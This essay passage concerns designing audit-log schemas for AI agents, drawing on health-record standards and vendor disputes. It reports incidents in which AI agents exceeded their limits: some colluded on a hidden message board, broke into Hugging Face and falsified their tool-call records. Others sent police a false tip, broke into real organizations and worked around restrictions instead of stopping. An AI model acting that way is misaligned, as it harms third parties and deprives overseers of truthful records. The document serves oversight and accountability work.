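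Bowker and Star warned that administrators could use the same codes to measure nurses and control how they work. The designers therefore had to decide how much to leave out, because a more detailed list would show more of nurses' work but leave them less room for judgment.

Suppose a clerk at a retailer corrects an agent's quantities every morning, but the logging schema has fields only for tool calls. The corrections won't appear in the log, so the retailer may conclude that the agent works well alone and move the clerk to another job. If the log does include the corrections, the retailer can see that the agent needs the clerk's help, but it can also count how many corrections the clerk makes in an hour.

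### Giving a reason for a blank

FHIR lets the sender of a record explain a missing value with one of 15 codes. If a laboratory never ran the glucose test, the result could contain these lines and no value:

```
"code": { "coding": [ { "system": "LOINC", "code": "1554-5" } ] },
"dataAbsentReason": { "coding": [ { "code": "not-performed" } ] }
```

A schema for agents could borrow several of the codes. Here is how they might apply to a missing approval.

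| FHIR code | Meaning for an approval field | What the auditor should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not-applicable | This kind of order needs no approval | Check the company's rule |
| temp-unknown | The manager has not decided yet | Look again later |
| not-asked | The recorder never queried the approval system | Query that system directly |
| unsupported | The agent software cannot record approvals | Look for another source |
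| masked | The deployer is withholding the value, for example for privacy | Request disclosure |
| error | The connection to the approval system failed | Report a record-keeping fault |

These distinctions are finer than the "not applicable", "not recorded" and "withheld" suggested earlier for the core fields, and an auditor would follow up each one differently. FHIR also has a plain "unknown", which a deployer could use for every missing value. An agent schema should either forbid it in core fields or require deployers to publish how often they use it.

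A code of this kind can explain a blank field only in a record that exists, so it doesn't help if the software never created a record of the refused order. FHIR partly solves this by allowing an empty list to include the reason it is empty. An empty allergy list marked "nilknown" means somebody checked and found no allergies, while "notasked" means nobody checked. In the regulator's query of 20 deployers, six returned zero because they didn't log refusals. If each deployer's list of refusals had included a similar code, those six zeros would have been marked "not recorded".

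### Hospital logs that hospitals could delete

A deployer may also be able to remove events that the schema correctly includes. *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology*, published in December 2013 by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, surveyed this problem. A contractor had recommended safeguards against fraud, including audit logs, which capture when, where and how someone enters data into a patient's record. The inspector general's office sent a questionnaire to all 864 hospitals that had received Medicare incentive payments for electronic health records by March 2012, and interviewed hospital staff on site.

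Nearly all the hospitals had the recommended audit functions, but 44% reported that they could delete their logs. Some could also disable or edit them. That ability doesn't show that any hospital had destroyed evidence. Because the hospitals were describing their own controls to an agency that investigates fraud, they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

Hash chains and outside receipts can expose deleted or edited log entries, but they can't reveal actions that were never recorded because logging was disabled. The only trace would be a gap in time, which would look the same as a period when the agent was inactive. The recorder should therefore write an entry whenever somebody turns it off or on, and send that entry to a system the person cannot control.

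In a recorded discussion, staff of the HHS Office of Inspector General added that hospitals were not fully using the safeguards, which matters because a complete log is little help if nobody reads it.

### Seven kinds of omission

For agents, omissions fall into at least seven classes. The examples extend the retailer's case.

| Class | What happened | What a log without it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
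| Refused and retried actions | The system rejected 500 units before the agent ordered 250 twice | The agent kept to its limit from the start |
| Reads without writes | The agent opened a rival supplier's confidential quote | The agent never saw the quote |
| Messages between agents | One agent asked another to place half the order | Two agents happened to order the same item |
| Actions through a screen | The agent ordered by clicking through the supplier's website | The agent browsed a page |
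| Memory changes | The agent saved a note that orders under $10,000 succeed | Next month's split orders have no apparent cause |
| Human edits | A buyer changed the quantity from 400 to 250 | The agent chose 250 |
| Effects on third parties | The supplier turned away another customer to fill the order | The purchase affected nobody else |

One event can belong to several classes. For example, an agent that submits a form on a stranger's website acts through a screen and affects a third party. The list is useful mainly because finding each class of event requires a different outside record. A file server's logs can confirm that an agent read a file, but they don't cover the agent's memory.

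Designers who start from tool calls can easily miss these classes, because a tool call that succeeds and changes something is the simplest event to observe. Ordinary engineering habits are enough to produce most of these omissions, though some may also suit a vendor.

### Copilot's missing file reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads a company's files to answer employees' questions. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, from the security company Pistachio, reports that in July 2025 Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without creating an entry in the audit log. Pistachio's Zack Korman noticed the fault while triggering log entries to test a product. Korman inferred that it could also happen by chance in ordinary use. Another researcher had told Microsoft about the problem a year earlier.

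According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important" and fixed it on August 17. Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to disclose the vulnerability to customers.

Published accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes an empty log, whereas Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store, were incomplete. The difference matters because an auditor can count events that lack a file name and ask why there are so many, but can't do so if the events themselves are missing.

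Korman could spot the fault by comparing the log with requests made minutes earlier and their answers. A customer investigating a leak months later would have only the log, with no sign that it was incomplete. The fix improved later records but could not show customers which earlier reads were missing. A vendor that repairs a logging fault should publish the affected dates and event types, and each deployer should add them to its statement of what its log covers.

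### What METR had to work with

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

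The investigators had a copy of the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. Few outside auditors have had this much data, but the transcripts did not record when each action happened. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

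Other gaps were harder to fill. The board was an incomplete record because agents had also communicated outside it. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, often because the agent's working environment had reset to an earlier state. A reset erased recent transcript entries and the agent's memory of that period, but messages the agent had already sent stayed on the board. The transcript alone could not show who had sent those messages.

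Some of the surviving entries were false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made a recorded tool call differ from what ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. A false entry is harder to notice than a blank one because it leaves no gap in the log.

A schema field for messages between agents would have missed the board if it covered only an approved messaging tool. Any two agents that can read from and write to the same storage could use it to communicate, so the schema should record access to shared storage even when nobody intended it for that purpose.

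### A false tip in two sets of records

On July 18, 2026, the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a page about the murder, the model filled in a tip form with an invented sighting and left the name and contact fields empty.

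Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. The police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, labeled as spam.

Anthropic had the model's transcript and the website had the tip, but nobody had connected them. Checking the model's actions against its instructions would have found no violation, because no instruction covered forms. If the log had marked every action that sent data to an outside organization, Anthropic could have listed those actions in July and checked which ones it had intended.

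Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with three other kinds of behavior, including getting around data restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A reader needs to see the refusal and the next attempt together to recognize that pattern, as with the split order.

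*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the tip was one case in a thousand runs or one in a hundred million.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In July it disclosed three break-ins at real organizations, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in. In all four tests, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, so a log that copied its "internet access" field from them would have been wrong each time. That field should come from a measurement,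 such as the network's own list of connections.

These incidents illustrate every class of omission except human edits. The argument for recording those edits rests on the examples of the nurses and the clerk who corrects the quantities.

### An omission test

A deployer can look for omissions before an incident by planting test actions and checking whether they appear in the log. An auditor should choose when to run these tests, so that the deployer cannot log more carefully on test days.

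| Class | Planted action | Record to compare with the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused and retried actions | Request an order above the limit | The ordering system's list of rejections |
| Reads without writes | Open a specially made file | The file server's access log |
| Messages between agents | Pass a unique phrase from one agent to another | The second agent's inputs |
| Actions through a screen | Submit a form on a test page | The page's server log |
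| Memory changes | Give the agent an invented preference to remember | Copies of its memory from before and after |
| Human edits | Change one quantity in a draft | The ordering system's earlier versions |
| Effects on third parties | Send an order to a test supplier | The test supplier's inbox |

The tester should control every system involved. The false police tip itself came from an automated test that ran on live websites.

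If a log loses 5% of one class of action at random, a test with 60 planted actions has about a 95% chance of exposing the loss. But losses are often not random. Copilot recorded most file reads but missed those made in certain circumstances, so a test of 60 identical requests might have missed the gap. Testers should vary the wording, file type, user permissions and route to the tool, which will probably expose more faults than repeating the same request.

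Comparing the log with a tool operator's log covers real actions as well as planted ones. Suppose the agent's log has 800 calls to a tool, the operator's log has 900, and 720 appear in both. The agent's log then lacks 180 calls that the operator recorded. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two overlapping catches, and the same formula gives the total number of calls:

> total ≈ (800 × 900) / 720 = 1,000

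The two logs contain 980 different calls between them, so about 20 are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that a gap in one log does not make a gap in the other more likely. If one network failure stopped both logs, the true number would be higher.

METR made a simpler comparison by sampling 100 messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because parts of many runs were missing. With a sample of 100, a figure near 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Auditors could run this check routinely to measure completeness without relying on the deployer's word.

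To find an agent's activity in the logs, the operator of an outside system has to know what to look for. PBS reports that two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not previously detected the activity, though their servers may have logged it. Agents should identify themselves when they use outside systems so that operators can find their requests later.

Both methods will find events that a product cannot record. The deployer should then mark that class of events "not recorded" in its coverage statement, with the dates, so that audit programs return "undecidable" for the affected rules. Otherwise the same gap will mislead the next auditor.

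Markers at the start and end of each run can reveal missing log entries. The end marker should include the number of entries of each type. If it lists 40 tool calls and the log has 37, three are missing. If there is no end marker, the auditor should treat the run as incomplete and not conclude that something never happened because it isn't in the log. After a reset, the software should write a marker with the time it returned to. All these markers need to be stored outside the agent's environment, or a reset will erase them too. They cannot reveal an action that the recorder never observed.

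After each incident, investigators should list the questions they could not answer and the record they would have needed to answer each one. The Hugging Face investigation would yield at least three requests: a time for every action, a marker for every reset, and a record of each command, written by the machine that ran it. The schema's maintainers can then decide whether to add a field, an event or a test. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious incidents in more depth. The list should also cover faults that harmed nobody, such as the Copilot fault Korman found in a product test.

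Old incidents can also test new searches. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a method that caught only half of all break-ins would still find all four about 6% of the time.

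### The case against logging more

Transcripts are expensive to read, even though storing them is cheap. METR spent about $400,000 worth of API credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that went to work on the message board and experiments. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

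A deployer who expects nobody to read the extra records has a good reason not to keep more free text, but only a weak reason to leave out structured fields, which a program can check. METR had to use an AI classifier to look for false tool calls, and the classifier missed some. If the machines that ran the commands had kept their own record in a fixed format, a short program could have compared that record with the list of tool calls. The omission test needs only short entries such as "file read" or "memory changed", which take little space.

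More complete logs also create legal risk. In the forum post *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, TonyRedmond (2025) joked that solid audit data is good unless you are the lawyer who may have to hand over the files. A company that expects to be sued has an interest in knowing less. Regulators have no reason to accept that interest as grounds for a schema that records less, but they should expect companies to act on it.

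The objection about workers is stronger. A log that records approvals and edits will show how long a manager looked at each order and how often a clerk overruled the agent. A manager who knows that the company counts approvals per hour may approve orders faster and check them less, which would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. The nurses Bowker and Star studied had the same problem, and part of the solution was to leave some work undescribed.

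A schema could require a person's name only when they commit the company's money or grant authority, and their job role for other edits. An investigator would then sometimes know that a buyer changed a quantity but not which buyer. Keystrokes and the time spent on a screen don't need to be recorded. The deployer could also agree with its staff not to use the log for performance reviews, but that promise is hard to enforce, so it is safer not to collect the most intrusive details at all.

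The last objection is that an agent's logged reasoning may not reflect why it acted, so recording it could mislead auditors. Anthropic's experience supports this. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. Researchers had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in its transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated.

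Logged reasoning was more useful in the Hugging Face case. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, often explicitly, and a log of actions alone would have contained much less of this evidence. The schema should therefore keep the reasoning field but define it as text the model produced, not as the cause of the action.

To test an agent's stated reason, an auditor needs the model's full inputs and access to the same version of the model. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. In the split-order case, an auditor could rerun the retailer's agent from the refusal, 20 times with the original error message and 20 times with the suggestion of smaller orders removed from it. If the agent split the order in 18 of the first set and two of the second, the error message would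 explain the split better than a plan to evade the limit would, whatever the agent had written at the time.

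## Deciding who controls the schema

An omission test can show that a log lacks refused orders or approvals, but somebody then has to agree to add them to the schema. The people who decide are often engineers at the companies whose products would have to change. They know best what their software can record, but their employers pay for the change and may not like what a fuller record would show.

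Schema capture occurs when dominant vendors control a shared schema in ways that serve them at the expense of its other users. It differs from influence, which any company can gain by sending good engineers to meetings. The U.S. Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) drew a similar line when it studied companies and hospitals that withheld patient data from each other. ONC's *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) defines information blocking as interference with the exchange or use of health data by someone who knows or should know that their conduct is likely to interfere and who has no reasonable justification for it.

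These elements also apply to schemas. A vendor has captured part of a schema if it used its position to decide what the schema contains, knew or should have known that the decision would leave other users worse off, and had no good reason for it, such as privacy or disproportionate cost. Employing half the editors gives a vendor influence, but isn't enough on its own to count as capture.

There are at least six routes to control, and each has an innocent explanation.

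| Route | How a dominant agent vendor could use it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying the editors | Its engineers write the drafts and decide which proposals to accept | Few other people have the time or knowledge |
| Making its own data model the core | The core fields match its product, and rivals have to translate | Many companies already use its model |
| Leaving costly or embarrassing fields optional | Products can omit refusals and approvals and still conform | The fields are sensitive or hard to produce |
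| Owning a required code system | Every record needs action codes that it licenses | Somebody has to pay for maintaining the codes |
| Pushing rivals' needs into extensions | Its own features get core fields, and a rival's do not | Few products have the rival's features |
| Selling the only practical implementation | Anyone may use the schema, but only its recorder works well | It invested before the others |

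An outsider who sees only the finished schema usually can't tell the two explanations apart. The clinical cases are useful because, for some of them, there is evidence of what the companies did and why.

### Controlling the connection

By the end of 2014 the US government had paid hospitals and doctors more than $28 billion to adopt certified EHR systems. Congress asked ONC to estimate how many vendors and providers were blocking information. ONC had received about 60 unsolicited complaints that year, most of them about vendors. Some vendors allegedly charged a fee each time a user sent, received or searched for a record. Others refused to connect to certain products, or offered terms so onerous that they amounted to a refusal.

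Several complaints involved Direct, a federal standard for secure messages between doctors. According to the complaints, some vendors made customers use the vendor's own messaging service even when ONC had certified an alternative. In another arrangement, doctors had to pick a recipient from a list of doctors in the same network instead of typing in an address. The software determined who could receive a message, even though the message format was open to everyone.

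The vendors argued that fees vary because products and levels of service vary, and that companies won't invest in better connections if they can't earn a return on them. ONC accepted part of this defense but thought these factors did not explain all the variation in prices. However, it could not confirm a single case, because it had not heard from the accused companies and had no access to their contracts or detailed costs. It never produced the estimate that Congress wanted, and in a separate statement it blamed this mainly on vendor contracts that forbade customers to discuss costs and restrictions.

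Hospitals also had motives to limit sharing. Research that ONC reviewed found that large hospital systems were more likely than others to exchange records internally and less likely to exchange them with competitors. But hospitals without significant market share also exchanged less with outsiders, as did hospitals in more competitive markets, so a company doesn't have to be dominant to fear losing customers.

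The dispute between Epic and Particle Health has gone further and is now in court. Epic is the largest US vendor of hospital record systems, and its customers treat more than 280 million people. Particle, a startup, retrieves medical records for other companies. In its complaint, Particle Health (2024) accuses Epic of using its hold on those records to take over the market for tools that insurers use to request and analyze them. Epic allegedly stopped answering requests from 34 of Particle's customers and demanded detailed information from new ones, so that connecting a customer could take over a month instead of less than two days (Healthcare Dive, 2025).

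Epic says it was protecting patient privacy. It had complained to Carequality, which runs a framework for exchanging records, that Particle let customers mislabel their requests and hide who was making them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* reports that a Carequality committee found that some of Particle's clients had made improper requests. Particle's chief executive told The Health Care Blog that Carequality had sided with Particle. Both accounts could be accurate if a few clients misbehaved and Epic's response went too far, but that is for the court to decide.

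In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed five of Particle's nine claims, leaving three antitrust claims and a claim that Epic had interfered with a contract. She found that Particle had described conduct "inconsistent with the rational behavior of a legitimate competitor", but had yet to show that Epic acquired its power willfully. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*, Epic then wanted to limit document exchange to three narrow subjects, and Particle said it needed more to answer Epic's arguments. Keeler (2025), in *Epic’s Two-Front War*, called the process "deadlocked".

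The Sequoia Project's *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending. Texas filed its own antitrust suit against Epic in December 2025. *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating how Epic grants or withholds access to data. Epic denies anticompetitive behavior. It says its products work with outside systems and its customers, not Epic, control access to the records.

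The allegations against Epic have not yet been proved, and they concern its conduct toward users of a shared network, not capture of a standard. But they matter for agent logs because a vendor that sells both agents and audit software could behave in a similar way. It could answer queries from its own audit product within a second and make a rival's customers wait a month, without breaking any rule about fields. To claim conformance, a vendor should therefore have to give every authorized auditor equal access and response times. Keeler's account also suggests that private complainants may struggle to prove unequal treatment. Texas had a stronger tool, a civil investigative demand, which let it obtain documents from Epic before it sued.

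### Keeping fields out of the core

In 2019 ONC proposed a rule that would make it easier for patients to send their records to apps of their choice. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic CEO sends letter to hospital customers* reports that in January 2020 Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, emailed the heads of hospital systems and urged them to sign a letter opposing the rule. About 60 health systems signed, according to KFF Health News' *About 60 Hospitals Join Epic In Fight Against HHS Rules* (2020).

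Epic's published objections were about privacy, and the problems they raised were real. HIStalk's *Epic Lists Its HHS Interoperability Rule Concerns* (2020) records that Epic cited a finding that 79% of health apps sold or shared data. Epic also pointed out that a patient's record can contain the medical history of family members who never agreed to disclose it. According to Davis, four privacy specialists replied that only Congress could change the privacy rules for apps, so delaying ONC's rule would not help.

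Epic also had commercial reasons to object. According to *ONC Should not Delay Release of New Rule* (2020), the proposal would have banned gag clauses about users' experiences and terms that depend on whether an app developer competes with the EHR vendor. CNBC (2020) reported that Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft supported the proposal. They had a commercial interest too, since companies that build health apps need data for them.

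The most instructive part of the letter, as quoted by HealthLeaders, is a request that the rule cover only data with a standardized format, such as the items in the US Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), ONC's list of basic clinical data. Vendors would not have to share anything else, even where their software already had an interface for it. The final rule limited the ban on information blocking to USCDI items at first, but extended it to nearly all electronic health information from October 2022.

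A similar limit in agent logging would make the choice of core fields much more important. If the law entitled auditors to core fields only, the retailer's vendor could record every approval in an extension and lawfully withhold those records from them. Vendors would then have a reason to resist each new core field, even if it was easy to produce.

The campaign does not meet the test for capture, because ONC controlled both the rule and the list, Epic argued its case openly, and the rule took effect over Epic's objections. Epic defended the email by saying the health department had encouraged such comments. In its statement on the final rule, Epic (2020) thanked the department for listening to its feedback.

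The clinical cases provide even less evidence that vendors deliberately push rivals' needs into extensions. A neutral-sounding rule can have that effect without any bad faith. Suppose a schema admits a field to the core if 80% of systems use it, and the three largest of 20 agent products account for 85% of all agents. If the rule counts agents, a field that only those three products support gets in. If it counts products, that field has only 15% support, while a field that only the other 17 support gets in with 85%. Designers should decide what to count before anyone proposes a field, and should let an auditor's need for a field override the count.

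### Owning the codes

Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes that American doctors use to bill for their services, is the clearest clinical example of an owner shutting out competition. The American Medical Association owns the copyright and charges for licenses. In 1983 it gave the agency that ran Medicare a free license. In return, the agency agreed to require the codes in its programs and not to use any competing system.

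A publisher of medical books challenged the arrangement, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Practice Management Information Corp. v. American Medical Association* that the AMA had misused its copyright by securing the promise not to use a competitor's codes. The case nearly meets all three parts of the test for capture, although the AMA is a doctors' association rather than a software vendor. The promise was in writing, so the court did not have to infer it from the AMA's market share.

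The AMA had reasonable arguments, and the court accepted some of them. It let the AMA keep its copyright because private bodies write many of the standards that governments adopt, and they might stop if adoption ended their copyright. The court also found no evidence that anyone had trouble accessing the codes. License fees help pay for regular updates. An editorial panel, made up mostly of doctors but with seats for insurers and hospitals, approves the updates.

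CPT remained dominant in billing after the ruling. In 2000, federal rules under HIPAA made it a national standard for electronic claims, so a clinic cannot avoid the codes by choosing different software. LOINC, the catalog of laboratory tests, is free to use, but its license still forbids using it to build a competing code system, and its upkeep depends on grants and contracts.

Whoever controls an agent schema with required action codes would need to settle how the codes are licensed and funded before vendors build products around them. Anyone should be able to use the codes without a fee, publish them in test sets and translate them into other systems. Somebody still has to pay the people who maintain them. A levy on vendors in proportion to revenue would raise the money without charging for each record, but the vendor with the most revenue would then be the largest funder.

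### What vendors bring

Standards fail without implementers, as HL7's version 3 messages largely did. Giving vendors influence can also make technical sense. HL7 designed version 2 around the limits of mainframe vendors' COBOL software, and a more elegant format would have excluded the systems that hospitals owned.

The strongest example in the incumbents' favor is the Argonaut Project, which HL7 announced in December 2014. FHIR was still a trial standard with many options, and two products could both support it yet exchange little data. The record-system vendors Epic, Cerner, MEDITECH, McKesson and athenahealth joined hospital groups such as the Mayo Clinic and Intermountain Healthcare to choose a workable subset of FHIR. They paid for the work and supplied many of the engineers.

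The Argonaut group focused on letting an approved app read common data from a patient's record. Its guides specified which FHIR resources and searches a server should support and how an app should log in. Apple used this work for the health records feature it introduced on the iPhone in 2018. HL7 built its main set of US profiles, US Core, on the Argonaut guides, and ONC's 2020 rule made US Core part of certification.

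Large vendors supplied the editors and shaped the core, two of the routes to capture, but the result helped small app developers and patients. A committee without those vendors would probably not have done better. The vendors could see at once which searches would overload a server, and once they had agreed on a guide, they had little excuse not to implement it.

However, the vendors didn't choose the data. Argonaut started from a list of common clinical data, such as medications, allergies and laboratory results, that the federal government had already defined for its incentive program, and the vendors worked out how to deliver it. Epic helped speed up FHIR, but five years later it fought over how much data the law would make vendors share. A company can sincerely support a common format and still resist a requirement to supply the data. Argonaut is therefore little evidence of whether agent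 vendors would volunteer to include a field for refused orders.

### Who is writing the rules for agents

OpenTelemetry belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Contributors elect its governance committee, and no more than two of the nine members may work for the same company. That limit does not apply to the engineers who edit the AI conventions. Much of the early editing came from engineers at Microsoft, which sells cloud services and models, and Traceloop, a startup that sold monitoring for AI applications.

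Vendors have a lot of influence over the conventions, but the contents give mixed evidence about whom that influence serves. The evaluation fields came from Pydantic AI, a small company's framework, which is hard to reconcile with control by large companies. Monitoring companies often charge by the volume of data, so they would earn more if products recorded every message by default, but OpenTelemetry chose the opposite default, citing privacy and cost. The lack of an approval field is more suspicious, though the reason may be that developers rarely need one for debugging. Showing that vendors had captured the conventions would require finding a workable proposal for the field that they had rejected without a good reason.

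The Agentic AI Foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol, which reserves fields for trace IDs but not for a principal. In February, the foundation announced that it had 146 members and that David Nalley, a director at Amazon Web Services, would chair its governing board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). New members include JPMorgan Chase and American Express, which are likely to deploy agents as well as build them, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

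A foundation's top-tier members can control its board even when they are a small share of the membership. Linux Foundation projects commonly give each top-tier member a board seat, while the lower tiers together elect a few directors. The Agentic AI Foundation started with eight top-tier members, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If each of those eight had a seat and the other 138 members shared four, the eight could outvote the other directors.

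The important decisions may also happen outside the board. The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, and under the governance rules the project adopted in 2025, its lead maintainers could veto the decisions of other maintainers. For someone who wants a field for the principal, that veto matters more than who employs the board's chair.

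TRACE is a specification for records of what an agent ran and which policies applied, backed by evidence from security hardware. OPAQUE led its development and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) notes that OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which protects data while software is processing it. Two other backers, AMD and Intel, make chips with the necessary features. All three companies could gain if regulators or customers came to expect this kind of evidence.

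OPAQUE says it gave the specification away for this reason. In the Linux Foundation's announcement (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, argues that such evidence works as a standard only if it is "not controlled by the vendor producing it". Giving up the specification is a real concession, because OPAQUE can no longer change the terms on its own. But a neutral host doesn't guarantee neutral contents. If TRACE stays dependent on special hardware, deployers will need that hardware whoever governs it. There may be a good security reason for the dependence, because ordinary software can falsify its own reports.

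It is also unclear who will run the technical work. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mention of the coalition from their statements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The announcement also reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. This is weak evidence of how many companies use TRACE, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

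Another new body will affect how auditors judge the records. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation in June to write criteria for assessing AI systems. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its 13 initial members, so they will help set tests for products like their own. The members also include Nemko, a testing and certification company, and Armilla AI, which works on insuring AI risks. Both would suffer if the criteria were too weak to detect faults. When a vendor passes, its customers can reuse the evidence in their own assessments. This saves work, but a lenient criterion for logs would mislead everyone who relies on that evidence.

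In Europe, a committee called JTC 21 writes the standards that support the AI Act, including one on logging. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally cited can presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so this figure describes who drafts the standards. It also counts small companies that deploy AI together with large vendors such as Microsoft.

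By the test adapted from ONC, all five bodies show influence and none shows demonstrated capture. This is weak reassurance because the bodies are young, their schemas are unfinished, and they have hardly voted on the most contested fields, such as approvals and refusals.

### Safeguards that could work

A balanced committee is the most familiar protection against control by one group. The American National Standards Institute, which approved HL7's version 2, asks that no single interest hold a majority of votes, or more than a third for safety standards. Suppose an agent-logging committee has ten voters each from vendors, deployers and auditors, and adding a field requires two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone attends, the vendors can't block a field that the other 20 voters support. If three auditors are absent, the field gets only 17 of 27 votes, or 63%, and is rejected.

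Auditors will often stay away unless somebody pays them. A weekly one-hour call with four hours of preparation takes about 500 hours over two years. A large vendor can treat that as part of an engineer's job, but a small audit firm would have to give up paid work. The EU already funds groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work. A logging body could do the same from its membership fees, with an independent panel choosing the recipients so that the largest members don't pick their own critics. Small vendors need support for the same reason, and the big companies in their voting group may not share their interests.

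Publishing objections costs much less. For every rejected field, the committee would publish the proposal, the votes broken down by employer, the reasons and any cost estimate. Outsiders could then apply the third part of the capture test, which concerns justification. A vendor that called an approval field too expensive would struggle to repeat that argument after a smaller competitor had shipped one. Contracts must also leave customers and auditors free to report missing fields, unlike the EHR contracts that hampered ONC.

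Royalty-free terms should cover the text, the action codes, the test sets and any patents that a product must use to conform. W3C already requires participants in its working groups to license such patents without a fee. The license should also let others copy the schema and continue it under a different name. Few people would do so, because a second schema would undo much of the benefit of sharing one, but the possibility gives the controlling vendors a reason to compromise.

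Requiring two independent implementations protects against a schema that only its author can build. The IETF asks for at least two that work together before it gives a specification its highest status. For TRACE, this would mean at least one complete implementation from a company that shares no code with OPAQUE. But the rule can give incumbents a veto, because a field that no large vendor implements will never qualify. The earlier suggestion to add a field to the core once two vendors have implemented it has the same problem. An open-source recorder or a deployer's own should therefore count as an implementation. When auditors need a field that vendors have ignored, the body should pay for an implementation.

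The most effective safeguard is probably to let an outside body decide which fields are required. In US health care, the federal health IT office (ONC) chooses the data in USCDI, the national core data set, and the standards body HL7 specifies how to represent it. For agents, a regulator or a council of auditors, deployers and affected businesses could decide that every record of a purchase must include refusals, approvals and the principal the agent acted for. Vendors would still define the formats, write the software and say what each field would cost.

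An outside body would make different mistakes. It might require a field that no product can generate, or keep old fields long after agents had changed. Companies would redirect their lobbying toward it, as Epic did with ONC. The published cost estimates and working implementations would help the body tell a real obstacle from reluctance. It should be able to delay a requirement for a fixed period when vendors show they need more time, but they should have to apply again, with new evidence, for any further delay.

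## Getting vendors to produce the logs

An outside body can decide that every purchase record must include refusals and approvals, but vendors still have to build these fields into their products, and deployers have to switch them on. US hospitals were slow to make a similar change. In 2008, only about 9% had even a basic electronic health record system. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered payments to hospitals and doctors who adopted one, which eventually cost more than $30 billion. By 2015, about 84% of hospitals had a basic system.

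### What the money bought

To collect the money, a hospital had to make "meaningful use" of a certified system. From 2015, Medicare also paid less to hospitals and doctors who did not. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. Once the program began, adoption rose by about 14 percentage points a year among eligible hospitals and 3 among ineligible ones, so the money probably caused most of the increase among eligible hospitals.

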